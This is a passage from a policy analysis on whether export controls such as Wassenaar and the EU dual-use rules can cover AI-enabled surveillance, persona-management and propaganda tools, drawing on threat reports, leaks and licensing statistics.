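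A second group of accounts in the same report asked ChatGPT for help with both propaganda and monitoring. Its users wrote about protests, petitions and traffic enforcement in the language of China's public security system, and one called its social media accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a discussion. They had ChatGPT write comments and draw cartoons about US technology policy. They also asked it to design a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send warnings. ChatGPT produced about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but did not explain how to collect it.

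OpenAI rated the second group's campaign Category One, the lowest of six levels on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation has spread. This rating means the campaign was active on one platform and showed no sign of spreading further. The first group didn't attract much genuine engagement either.

OpenAI has its own interests in this subject. It needs new data centres, and accounts connected to the second group had spread false claims that ChatGPT had leaked its users' data. A careless reader might conclude that opposition to data centres is a Chinese invention, though OpenAI acknowledges that the public was already worried about energy prices and that the campaign was trying to exploit this. Even if every detail is accurate, a company that chooses which cases to publish may well choose those that concern its own business or its government's rivals.

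Some contractors work for private clients. In the February 2026 report, OpenAI described accounts in several countries that defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. One user in Pakistan was connected to a for-hire operator and had instructions to make each fake account post 20 times a day. Another set of accounts belonged to people linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One of these people used ChatGPT to translate a list of services into English for unnamed clients and to edit a proposal for what seemed to be an election interference team in Africa. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI could not identify any events in Africa that matched these plans.

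Other operators create a fake institution instead of a crowd of fake accounts. In August 2026, OpenAI exposed a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute, which published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the articles on the institute's website, but did not use it to write any of the articles. The institute's own accounts had few subscribers, although related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 each.

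In October, OpenAI published two more cases of this type in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. The first was a Russian operation built around the Social Research Center, which posed as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. As Antoniuk explained in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the center hired real people in the region, who seem to have done honest research without knowing they worked for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to forge documents they could pass off as leaks and to write scripts for audio clips. Some of the false stories spread far enough for fact-checkers and officials to deny them. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI put this operation in Category Five, the highest rating it had given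 any campaign it had disrupted. But the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior.

The second operation, from Iran, invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to real publications. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone read. Getting an article into a real publication gives propagandists an audience that a new fake account would struggle to find.

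### What the sellers' own documents add

Leaked documents can fill some of the gaps in the threat reports because they come from the companies that build the systems. The closest match to the "cyber special operations" is GoLaxy, a Beijing company affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes its business as "social media monitoring and manipulation". Researchers at Vanderbilt University found and archived its internal documents, and the New York Times reported in August 2025 that these revealed extensive AI-supported operations aimed at Western social media. The documents also described profiles of more than 100 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied running a bot network or profiling people in this way. The documents are good evidence of what the company was building and who it hoped to build it for, but they don't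 establish how many people its posts reached.

Groups were selling influence operations well before language models became widely available. In February 2023, a consortium of journalists led by the non-profit Forbidden Stories exposed an Israeli group known as Team Jorge, after reporters had posed as clients. The group showed them software called AIMS, which it said controlled more than 30,000 fake profiles, some with their own email addresses and payment details. It also demonstrated what looked like access to other people's Gmail and Telegram accounts. Team Jorge combined a persona-management system with hacking, so it was closer to the spyware trade than most of the operators that use ChatGPT are. Its leader, Tal Hanan, denied any wrongdoing. The group's claims about the elections it had influenced deserve some suspicion because it made them to people it believed were prospective clients.

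Meliorator is a similar system, but it had no outside seller. In July 2024, American, Canadian and Dutch agencies reported that people affiliated with RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had used it to create and run fictitious accounts on X. The US Justice Department identified 968 such accounts. The software stored each false identity as a "soul" and its intended actions as "thoughts". Meliorator supported influence operations, and the agencies didn't describe it as a tool for monitoring critics.

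Two leaks from 2025 concern censorship. In March, TechCrunch reported on a dataset of about 133,000 examples that a researcher had found on an unsecured server in China. The examples were for a language model that would flag sensitive posts, including complaints about corrupt officials and rural poverty. Such a model would closely resemble Product A, the moderation classifier, but would apply a censor's policy instead of a platform's. Nobody has established who built the system or whether it went into use.

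The other leak came from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells equipment and software for inspecting and blocking internet traffic. Journalists and human rights groups, including Amnesty International, reported in September 2025 that its customers included Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. Geedge's products let a government monitor people and cut off websites or VPNs, but they don't write posts or run fake accounts. Of the vendors here, Geedge sells the products most like the surveillance exports that licensing offices already handle.

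At least one American company sells persona management openly. 404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of 'Synthetic Influencers' to Manipulate Social Media* describes Doublespeed, a start-up backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Doublespeed offers clients control of "thousands of social accounts" and says it imitates natural use on physical devices so that platforms' algorithms treat the content as human. 404 Media notes that this would clearly break the rules of every major social network. Doublespeed's advertising doesn't prove that its product works, but the company has a name, investors and a website, so a regulator could find it much more easily than a team in a Chinese police office.

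### How much difference does the AI make?

In a few of these cases, we can roughly compare the effect of the text with the effect of how it was spread. One of the Rybar users generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most successful got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 on an account with 827. Six tweets are a tiny sample, and their wording differed, but it would be hard to explain such a gap by the quality of the writing.

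"Stop News", a Russian operation apparently run by a marketing company, is a similar case. OpenAI banned it in 2024 and found it again in 2025. By then the operators were using ChatGPT to write scripts for short videos, and other companies' models to generate a newsreader. The operation's 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared them or that news outlets had cited them. Its main X account had 172 followers.

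OpenAI first put Stop News in Category Three, partly because British websites appeared to have partnered with it. VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign digital interference, and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add their content without the websites' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered its rating to Category Two. It is reassuring that OpenAI published the correction, but the original error shows how easily an outside investigator can mistake a propagandist's claims for real achievements.

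The ratings reflect where a message travelled, not how many people believed it. OpenAI put the campaign for Rudnev at the low end of Category Four because some of its articles appeared on Argentine news sites, although its Facebook posts typically received fewer than ten reactions, comments or shares. Rybar's operation was rated at the top of Category Three, despite its enormous following, because no mainstream outlet had picked it up. None of these threat reports measured whether readers changed their minds.

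The best evidence on that point comes from outside the companies. In *Generative propaganda* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied a website with Russian links before and after it began using a language model to rewrite articles. After the change, the site published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers also showed articles from both periods to American adults and found the later ones about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones.

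A propagandist would benefit from producing more at the same quality. But the site may also have changed in other ways, and people in a survey read what the researchers give them, which they might not do online. The study is stronger evidence that AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce than that it makes propaganda more effective. In October 2026, OpenAI reached a similar view of the Russian and Iranian operations, saying they "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", though AI made some of the work easier.

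### Whom could a licensing office reach?

An export licence needs an exporter, something that crosses a border, and a recipient officials can assess. The cases differ widely on all three.

| Case | End user | What crosses a border | Specialised seller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qianyue assistant | Chinese authorities, according to its sellers | ChatGPT's help with code and sales material | Yes, in China |
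| Influence for hire with Claude | Political clients in several countries | Access to Claude, and a service for clients | Yes, but hidden |
| "Cyber special operations" | Chinese police | Posts and threats, plus some use of ChatGPT | None identified |
| Mali's surveillance platform | A government | Access to Claude, until the ban | None identified |
| GoLaxy | Probably Chinese state bodies | Posts on foreign platforms | Yes, in China |
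| Meliorator | People affiliated with RT | Posts on X | No, an in-house system |
| Geedge Networks | Foreign governments | Equipment and software | Yes, in China |
| Doublespeed | Commercial clients | Depends on the client | Yes, in the United States |

Geedge is the only clear case of a specialised product going from a seller in one country to a government in another. The exporter is Chinese, so an American or European licensing office would have no authority over the sale unless the product contained parts or software from a country whose export rules cover such sales. GoLaxy's work for domestic clients wouldn't involve exporting the product, even if its posts appeared in the United States.

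The Western technology that did cross borders was usually general-purpose. The Chinese, Russian and Iranian operators used VPNs to reach ChatGPT from countries it isn't meant to serve, and asked it to translate, tidy up a report or fix some code. They didn't buy a persona-management system from OpenAI. Officials reviewing ChatGPT as a product would find nothing in its design specific to propaganda, and they would have to identify the customers before they could review them.

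Rules based on the end user would fit some of these cases better than others. Police forces and interior ministries are at least recognisable customers. The first group in the June 2026 report probably worked for a private technology company and the Stop News team for a marketing firm. The Rudnev campaign relied partly on a user in Pakistan connected to a for-hire operator. A rule that named only security agencies would miss all three, but covering every marketing company with a foreign government client would also apply the rule to many tourism campaigns.

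The threat reports probably also overstate the importance of hosted American models. OpenAI and Anthropic can investigate people who log in to their services, but they learn about a model on a police server only if someone mentions it, as the person who wrote the Chinese status reports did.

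## What did the Wassenaar controls on surveillance and intrusion software achieve?

Governments first added surveillance tools to export control lists after disclosures much like the recent ones about AI. During and after the Arab Spring of 2011, journalists reported that Western companies had supplied monitoring technology to governments that critics accused of serious human rights violations. Bloomberg linked Nokia Siemens technology to torture in Bahrain, the French company Amesys faced a lawsuit over Libya, and an Italian firm pulled out of a monitoring project in Syria. Human rights groups then campaigned for limits on such sales. *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (Korzak, 2025) describes the export control changes that followed in 2013 as the first international effort to regulate commercial spyware directly.

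Before 2012, some surveillance products needed a licence, but only because they used strong encryption, which the Wassenaar list had covered for years. Between 2012 and 2019, the members added five entries specifically for surveillance.

| Year | Entry | What it covers, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 5.A.1.f | Equipment that intercepts mobile phones, such as fake phone towers |
| 2013 | 5.A.1.j | Systems that analyse internet traffic and map people's relationships |
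| 2013 | 4.A.5 | Systems that generate, command or deliver intrusion software |
| 2019 | 5.D.1.e | Software with which police analyse communications data |
| 2019 | 5.A.4.b | Forensic tools that get past a device's login and extract its data |

The dual-use list is supposed to contain civilian items that also matter to military capabilities. Bromley and Maletta think "single-use" would describe these five better, because companies make them only for police and intelligence agencies. Human rights concerns were a large part of the reason for listing the 2013 items, and Korzak treats this as a precedent for the Wassenaar Arrangement.

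### Controlling the system around the spyware

The members adopted the internet surveillance and intrusion entries at the same time, in 2013. The intrusion entry caused years of argument, mainly because of its unusual structure, while the surveillance entry caused little.

The entry starts from a definition. To count as intrusion software, a program has to meet two conditions:

- **Evasion:** its makers specially designed or modified it to escape monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as sandboxing, which confines a program to its own part of a device.
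- **Interference:** it extracts or changes data, or it alters a program's "standard execution path" so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

The 2013 text controlled equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, though intrusion software itself doesn't need a licence. It also controlled "technology" for developing intrusion software. In export law, "technology" includes technical plans and technical assistance.

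Anderson's report for the digital rights group Access Now, *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, applies these rules to the spyware company FinFisher. Its FinSpy program is intrusion software, so the rules don't control it. They do control the console that operates FinSpy, the server that communicates with it, and a product that infects people's devices through websites.

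This roundabout design made sense because antivirus companies and researchers often send one another samples of malicious software, and a control on the software itself could have required a licence each time a sample went abroad. Experts involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they wanted to curb the trade in systems that spread intrusion software. They didn't want to restrict malware samples or exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), because security researchers often have legitimate uses for both.

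### Why security researchers objected

Many researchers thought the text would restrict their work anyway. Penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to simulate an attack on its systems, was one of their main examples. Suppose a bank in Singapore hires a firm in Boston to do this. The critics' argument would run as follows:

1. The tester writes a small program that slips past the bank's antivirus software and copies a file, to prove that a thief could do it. The program evades a monitoring tool and extracts data, so it is intrusion software.
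2. The small program doesn't need a licence. But the tester built and delivered it with a larger product, specially designed for generating and delivering such programs, and the entry controls that product.
3. The firm sends the larger product to a colleague in Singapore. This is an export, so the firm needs a licence before the test can begin.

The control on technology could cover vulnerability reports. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a foreign company's phone and emails the company an explanation of how to get around the sandbox. The company needs the explanation to repair the flaw, but it would also help someone develop intrusion software. Wassenaar rules exempt technology in the public domain, so the researcher could in principle avoid the control by publishing the explanation before the company had fixed the flaw, but that would be much worse for the phone's users. Privacy International's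 *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* reported that the officials who drafted the controls had never intended to catch legitimate research tools, but the organisation was still worried about the wording on technology.

*Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) raises a more basic objection, that the definition describes ordinary programming techniques. Microsoft's Detours library changes the execution path of other programs. Developers use it to monitor software and repair security flaws, and malware authors use it too. BlackICE, an early personal firewall, installed itself by changing the execution path of Windows. Software that repairs a running server may have to search the server's memory for components that a protective countermeasure has moved.

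Bratus and colleagues were just as worried about the control on tools that generate intrusion software. Some researchers build programs that write exploits automatically, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is dangerous and helps developers decide what to fix first. Programmers make progress by automating work they once did by hand. Bratus and colleagues argued that the entry controlled the automated tools but not the same work done by hand.

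They proposed controlling exfiltration software instead, meaning software designed to send out data it didn't create, unless the data's creator or a user or administrator of the computer had given informed permission. Spyware is of little use if it can't secretly send back what it finds, while most repair tools don't need to do this. The proposal is attractive because it targets the harmful act, but permission isn't a technical feature of a program. The same product might copy files from a bank that agreed to a penetration test and from a dissident who didn't agree to surveillance.

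A year later, Bratus (2015) argued in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* that software in general cannot be judged by its capabilities alone. That approach is established in export control, and it appeals to regulators because it spares them the difficult job of judging intent. If Bratus is right, it would suit language models especially poorly, because the same model can sort posts for a moderator or a censor.

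### The case that the text was narrow

Anderson compared the new entries with sales brochures, manuals and public accounts of real products, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. On this reading, both 2013 entries apply to a small group of specialised systems that have no purpose except surveillance. The words "specially designed" exclude products that merely happen to be useful for intrusion. Metasploit, a well-known penetration-testing program, is exempt because the Wassenaar rules don't control software that is generally available to the public and doesn't need substantial support from the seller. Tools for finding software flaws count as debuggers, which the definition excludes by name. Anderson also believed that the intrusion software entry didn't cover the trade in exploits.

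The two sides even disagreed about one firewall, BlackICE. Bratus and colleagues used it to show how far the definition reached, while Anderson listed it among the products that weren't intrusion software. Anderson seems to be right. BlackICE changed how Windows ran, but it was meant to block attackers, not to hide from security software, so it would not meet the evasion condition. Bratus and colleagues have a stronger case with tools that do defeat a protection, such as the software that searches a server's memory. Many of these would be exempt as publicly available software, but a specialist tool that a small firm sells privately, with substantial support, would not.

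A drawback of the exemption for publicly available software is that it leaves out the cheap spyware that people buy to watch a spouse or child. Anderson notes that this spyware is subject to other laws in the United States and elsewhere.

Anderson's reassurance depended on officials reading the text the same way, and the report urged them not to stretch it to cover exploits. Bromley and Maletta have since found indications that some governments use the entry to control exploits and advanced penetration-testing tools, so the researchers' fears were not simply a misreading. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) reviewed the debate and its history and also found many ambiguities in attempts to define such tools.

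### The US proposal and its withdrawal

In 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the 2013 entries. Companies, security researchers and non-governmental organisations criticised them as far too broad. In a public comment that July, Bratus (2015) wrote that the rules would directly affect academic research and damage American cyber-defence companies. The department had published answers to common questions, but Bratus thought these still left the rules too broad and ambiguous. The government abandoned the proposal the same year.

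It then renegotiated the text with the other Wassenaar members, who changed it in 2016 and 2017. The entry now refers to the "command and control" of intrusion software instead of operating and communicating with it. New notes exempt vulnerability disclosure and the response to cyber incidents. They don't explicitly exempt penetration-testing tools or exploits, so the changes helped the researcher with the phone more than the bank's tester.

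These exemptions depend on what someone is doing rather than on the technical features of what they send. A researcher can explain to a phone's maker how to escape the phone's sandbox without a licence when reporting the flaw, but might need one to sell the same explanation to a spyware company. The negotiators had in effect accepted part of the argument about intent.

The United States adopted the amended controls in 2021, eight years after the original agreement. A licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports allows companies to send items for legitimate cybersecurity work to most destinations without applying for a licence. Korzak argues that the long gap between American and European implementation limited or delayed whatever effect the controls might have had. For several years, the American debate was mostly about cybersecurity and much less about the human rights abuses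 that had prompted the controls.

### Licences and denials in the European Union

The EU implemented the entries much sooner. Bromley and Maletta have collected its licensing figures for 2015 to 2022. More recent figures come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), and the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore has reported figures for intrusion software in 2024.

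| Year | Phone interception | Internet surveillance | Intrusion-software systems | Denials, all surveillance items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 98 | 10 | 7 | No figure |
| 2016 | 111 | 3 | 25 | 17 |
| 2017 | 168 | 8 | 16 | 34 |
| 2018 | 127 | 20 | 13 | No figure |
| 2019 | 31 | 5 | 8 | 81 |
| 2020 | 24 | 3 | 10 | 32 |
| 2021 | 96 | 1 | 11 | 35 |
| 2022 | 216 (applications) | 16 (applications) | 20 (applications) | 37 |
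| 2023 | No figure | No figure | No figure | 20 |
| 2024 | 233 (applications) | No figure | 18 (applications) | 13 |

Intrusion software is a small part of this trade, with 7 to 25 licences or applications a year. The 2022 and 2024 figures by type count applications, including any that officials refused, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier figures. Part of the apparent jump in 2022 may be due to this change.

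Officials do refuse some sales, but a much smaller share than in 2019. Of the 34 denials in 2017, 13 were for intrusion-software systems, and member states licensed only 16 such systems that year. In 2019, they issued 81 denials and just 44 licences for surveillance items. In 2024, they issued 13 denials and 293 authorisations, refusing about 4% of the cases they decided. This was still higher than the rate for other dual-use items, which was about 2.6%, with 487 denials and 18,549 individual licences.

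Denials may have fallen because exporters learned not to apply for sales that would be refused, because officials became more lenient, or because different countries are reporting. Only 14 of the 27 member states supplied data on surveillance exports for 2022. The totals omit the police force or ministry behind each order and don't distinguish approvals for penetration-testing tools from approvals for spyware. They also leave out sales that companies gave up on before applying, and discouraging such sales may be one of the most important effects of a licensing rule.

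Forensic tools barely appear in the EU figures, which contain only two licences or applications for them in 2021 and 2022 combined. Il Sole 24 Ore reports no applications in 2024. Yet Bromley and Maletta found at least 15 companies in the EU that make such tools. They suggest that the products may not meet the technical standards in the entry, in which case their export would not appear in these statistics.

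The figures should improve somewhat, because the European Commission agreed on a common method for collecting them in 2024. The Commission has also begun evaluating the whole dual-use regulation, according to its *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026).

### Better records, but continued abuse

The controls gave governments a record of who sells these tools, to whom and for what stated purpose. Wassenaar members tell one another when they deny a dual-use export to a country outside the group, which makes it harder for a buyer to try one supplier after another. A licensing requirement also allows officials to stop a sale and prosecutors to charge a company that doesn't apply for a license. Switzerland went further in 2015 by requiring its authorities to refuse a permit for internet or mobile surveillance equipment if they have reason to believe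 that the recipient will use it for repression.

Most members have no such rule, and the Wassenaar Arrangement doesn't require one. Its guidance recommends that members consider human rights when they export conventional weapons but makes no equivalent recommendation for dual-use items, and each government makes its own licensing decisions. Governments have therefore approved some questionable exports within the rules. Bulgaria approved surveillance sales to Azerbaijan, and Greece, another EU member, admitted that it had licensed the company Intellexa to export its Predator spyware to Madagascar.

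Export controls also do little about governments that spy on their own citizens with tools they have already bought. In 2021, an international group of journalists revealed widespread abuse of Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Several EU governments were apparently among its users, and a European Parliament inquiry found in 2023 that some had broken EU law. Companies don't ordinarily need a licence to move these surveillance items between EU countries, so a spyware company in the EU can supply another EU government without the checks that a sale to Madagascar would require.

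The public can rarely examine licensing records. Bromley and Maletta identify Britain and Switzerland as the main exceptions, because both countries publish enough detail to pick out surveillance licences. In 2019, Novalpina Capital, an investment firm that had bought into NSO Group, claimed that the company had received export licences from Bulgaria and Cyprus. Both governments denied it, and there was no public register where outsiders could check. A US law of August 2025 requires an annual report to Congress on licence applications and enforcement, but only aggregate statistics will be public.

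Korzak sees the limited membership as another serious weakness, since neither Israel nor China belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement. In their survey, Bromley and Maletta found 188 companies in 31 states that make the kinds of surveillance tool they studied. Of these, 43 make spyware, and 18 of the 43 are in states outside the arrangement, including 11 in Israel. However, 16 of those 18 are in places that apply the Wassenaar list through their own laws or EU law. The other two are in China, where the researchers acknowledge that they had fewer sources and probably missed some companies.

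Non-membership is therefore less of a loophole than it appears, but applying the list doesn't guarantee strict licensing. Israel's rules on intrusion software, for example, are looser than the 2013 Wassenaar text. Companies can also move, as FinFisher reportedly did when it shifted its spyware work to offices in non-member states after the intrusion controls came in. Other companies stayed and complied. One European maker of internet surveillance systems saw an advantage in being controlled, because it could expect more political and economic support from its government. This may help compliance, but it also suggests that a licence can serve as an official endorsement.

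There is good evidence that the controls created records of many sales and blocked some, but much weaker evidence that they reduced the overall use of spyware against journalists and dissidents. Nobody knows how much abuse would have occurred without the controls, so later scandals do not by themselves prove that they failed.

### Forty-two governments have to agree

Any new entry needs the consent of every Wassenaar member, including Russia. The most recent surveillance entries date from 2019. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), the pandemic then prevented another annual plenary until the end of 2022. By then, Russia had begun its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and agreement had become much harder. The European Commission (2025) blamed Russia's behaviour for the small number of changes that Wassenaar and similar groups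 made to their lists in 2024.

The members can still agree on some changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that in December 2025 they updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic materials, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The statement mentions no change to the surveillance entries. It also doesn't list rejected proposals, so it is unclear whether Russia blocked a surveillance entry or nobody proposed one. The next plenary is due in December 2026.

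The EU has started to work around the problem. In 2025, for the first time, it added items to its own control list that the international groups had not adopted but all its member states had agreed to control. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the new list took effect on 15 November 2025. Bromley and Maletta think the EU could use the same approach to control new kinds of surveillance tools.

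So far, the EU has prioritized other goods over surveillance tools. *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the next update, announced in September 2026, added equipment for making semiconductors, some advanced computing chips, and several industrial materials and machines. None of the additions it describes is a surveillance tool. The EU published the update in its official journal on 19 November, according to *Check your material master*, a guide from AEB, which sells trade software.

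An EU entry can take effect without Russia's consent, but it binds only exporters under EU jurisdiction. Of the 43 spyware makers in the survey, 27 are outside the EU. A Wassenaar entry would reach more of them, but the consensus rule also makes mistakes hard to correct. The members needed four years to add the exemptions for security research, when they could still negotiate with Russia fairly normally. If they adopted a badly worded entry on AI tools today, any member could block a correction.

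## Do existing control lists and catch-all rules cover these tools?

Governments wrote the five surveillance entries on the Wassenaar list for tools that intercept communications or break into devices. Software that reads public posts does neither, and software that writes posts is even further from what the entries were written for. Two of the entries come fairly close to covering Product B, the police monitoring system, because they cover tools that search for particular people and map their relationships. If neither entry applies, a government may still be able to require a licence because of who the buyer is or what the buyer plans to do.

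### The two closest entries

Entry 5A001.j covers systems that monitor internet traffic in bulk. According to the Council of the European Union, such a system must work on a "carrier class" network, such as a country's internet backbone. It must also extract and index the traffic, search it using "hard selectors", and map the relationships between people. Hard selectors are details tied to an individual. Bromley and Maletta quote the Wassenaar list's examples, which include names, email addresses, phone numbers and group affiliations.

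Product B can search for names and groups and work out who knows whom from replies and shared posts. But it collects the posts from websites, not from the backbone, so the entry doesn't cover it. The Council adds that the entry doesn't apply to social networks or commercial search engines, because they process data their users have given them.

This result is a little odd, given the entry's purpose. The Council is concerned that a government could sort internet traffic by ethnicity, religion or politics, map a whole population and pick out dissidents. Anyone watching the internet backbone can still see who connects to what, but encryption now hides much of what people send. Public posts contain opinions in plain text, so a police force might learn more about what people think from Product B than from a listed system.

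Entry 5D001.e covers software that police use to analyse data from communications companies. For example, detectives investigating a kidnapping might order a phone company to hand over a suspect's messages and call records. The data reaches them through an interface for lawful interception, and their software searches it by phone number, maps the suspect's contacts and tracks the suspect's movements. An exporter would need a licence for that software. The entry doesn't cover the system the phone company uses to comply with the order.

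Product B also fails this test, as long as it reads only public posts. If its maker added a module for analysing intercepted data from phone companies, that module might well need a licence. The other three products fall well outside both entries, though strong encryption could put any of the four on the list for a reason unrelated to surveillance.

### When a model counts as part of a listed product

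Control lists also cover some of the software and knowledge behind listed products, so a model could need a licence without having an entry of its own. In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, Brockmann explains that a model may count as controlled software if a developer "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a listed item. It may also count as controlled "technology", but only if the listed item requires it to reach the performance or functions described in the entry.

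Basic machine-learning algorithms rarely meet this standard because they have so many other uses. Training data can be more revealing because someone has to select and label it. Brockmann suggests that officials treat those choices as evidence of what the developer wanted the model to do.

If a contractor labels thousands of intercepted messages so that a model can rank them inside a police monitoring centre, the finished model might count as software specially designed for a listed product. These rules would not apply to the 133,000 examples that a researcher found on an unsecured server in China, which were meant to teach a model to flag complaints about corruption and poverty. Their labels make the purpose just as clear, but no entry covers censorship classifiers, so there is no listed product for the data to support.

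Product D is a general-purpose model, and Brockmann is fairly definite that export controls can't cover every transfer of such widely applicable models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. Governments also differ in how strictly they interpret "specially designed", and some companies and researchers may not realise that they are exporting anything.

### What "specially designed" means

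The EU's definition of a cyber-surveillance item could cover products that are not on any control list. To qualify, a product must be specially designed for the covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems.

The European Commission's original draft referred to "covert intrusion", which would have limited the definition to hacking tools. *The new rules for export control of cyber-surveillance items in the EU*, a study for the Dutch foreign ministry (van Daalen, van Hoboken and colleagues, 2021), traces how the wording changed. The Council wanted to remove the category from the binding articles and mention it only in the introductory text, where it replaced "intrusion" with "surveillance". The final regulation put the category back in the articles but kept the word "surveillance". Reading public posts involves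 no intrusion, so Product B could meet the definition only because of this change.

The Council interprets "specially designed" to mean that covert surveillance was the main purpose of the product's design. Van Daalen and colleagues had proposed a looser test, borrowed from Wassenaar drafting guidelines of 1996, under which a product qualifies if its design includes "particular features" for covert surveillance. A program that advertisers use to study their customers, but that can also list everyone who posted from a demonstration, would probably meet the features test but not the main-purpose test.

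The program Maltego shows why it matters which part of a product officials examine. It draws graphs of connections between people and organisations, and its users include police, intelligence agencies and human rights lawyers. Other companies make plug-ins for it. Van Daalen and colleagues describe some that gather as much as possible about a person from hundreds of public sources, and others that can search for people whose surnames suggest a certain ethnicity. Maltego itself is a general tool, but such a plug-in could well be specially designed for surveillance.

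Product B should pass on either reading, because its maker built it so that police could watch accounts, and the definition doesn't exclude surveillance with a good purpose. Products A, C and D have other main purposes, so they fail here whatever the rest of the definition means.

### Can reading public posts be covert?

Bromley and Maletta class social-media analytics as a tool of overt surveillance, since anyone can read a public post and its writer presumably expects strangers to see it. In an October 2024 commentary for SIPRI, they raised a similar doubt about facial recognition. It's hard to argue that a system was designed for covert surveillance if its pictures come from street cameras that everyone can see.

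The Council's guidelines allow a broader reading. They call surveillance covert when a person "cannot objectively expect" it. This can include collecting data in a public place, if someone then processes it for purposes that the person doesn't know about. For example, a woman who complains about a hospital on her town's Facebook page probably doesn't expect police software to combine the complaint with nine years of her other posts, guess her religion and add her to a list of likely protest organisers.

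Van Daalen and colleagues go further, arguing that surveillance is covert if a person doesn't know whether and how someone is using information to target her specifically. They rely on the European Court of Human Rights, which has treated keeping a secret register on someone as surveillance. They conclude that software for analysing public sources "will almost always" meet the EU definition, and they recommend that its exporters carry out a human rights impact assessment.

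Their reading suits the purpose of the law better, because police can use a public post to arrest someone as easily as a private one. But it stretches the ordinary meaning of "covert", and an exporter could reasonably cite the Council's statement that surveillance is covert "in particular" when people can't perceive it and adjust their behaviour. Product B probably qualifies when it builds profiles of individuals without their knowledge, but is less likely to qualify when it only summarises what people in a city are talking about.

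### Analysing data, and the exception for commerce

The rest of the definition is easier for Product B to satisfy. The Council explains that a product needs only one of the four listed capabilities, so software that analyses posts can qualify even if another program collects them. Social media sites are information systems. The Council excludes street cameras because they film a place and don't take data from such a system. Van Daalen and colleagues observe that this could produce the strange result that facial recognition built only for street cameras escapes the definition, while software that takes photographs from websites falls within it.

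The surveillance must also concern people. Van Daalen and colleagues mention SaferCity, a research system that detected public safety incidents from Twitter posts during the Occupy Wall Street protests in New York. A tool that reports a fire or a blocked road may not monitor anyone in particular. If it also identifies who called for the road to be blocked, it is closer to Product B.

The regulation's introductory text says that purely commercial uses, such as billing, marketing and measuring user satisfaction, generally don't carry the risks the regulation addresses. A soft-drink company might use sentiment analysis, which estimates the mood of posts, to see whether people like a new flavour. A government could use similar software to find the organisers of a protest. If the maker designed the software for marketers and sells it unchanged to an interior ministry, the use is no longer commercial,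 but the product still doesn't meet the main-purpose test. That would be much harder for the maker to argue if it had added a police dashboard or advertised the software for tracking activists.

Companies also can't avoid the definition just by building a surveillance system out of ordinary parts. The Council says that a basic monitoring tool may not qualify on its own, but the "entire system" could once the tool works together with AI or big data technologies. A firm that combines a post collector, a general-purpose model and a map of people's contacts would have to assess the whole system.

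This does little to cover the company that supplied the model. The Council asks exporters to consider whether their product could become part of an abusive system, but Bromley and Maletta's commentary suggests that the catch-all would cover a component only if that component was specially designed for covert surveillance. And if a ministry bought the collector from one company and the model from another, then had its own staff connect them, no exporter would have sold it a surveillance system.

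### Writing propaganda isn't surveillance

Unlike surveillance, which takes information from people, propaganda sends it to them. Van Daalen and colleagues find support for this distinction in the drafting history. The Commission's draft covered tools for "incapacitating or damaging" a system, but the final text does not. They conclude that jamming communications, damaging systems and distorting information are not surveillance. The Council likewise considers that phone-jamming equipment, though on the control list, is not a cyber-surveillance item because it collects no data.

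Product C, the persona-management system, creates fake people and posts in their names. It may use its targets' posts to tailor what each persona says, but its main purpose is deception, so it falls outside the definition regardless of how much harm it does.

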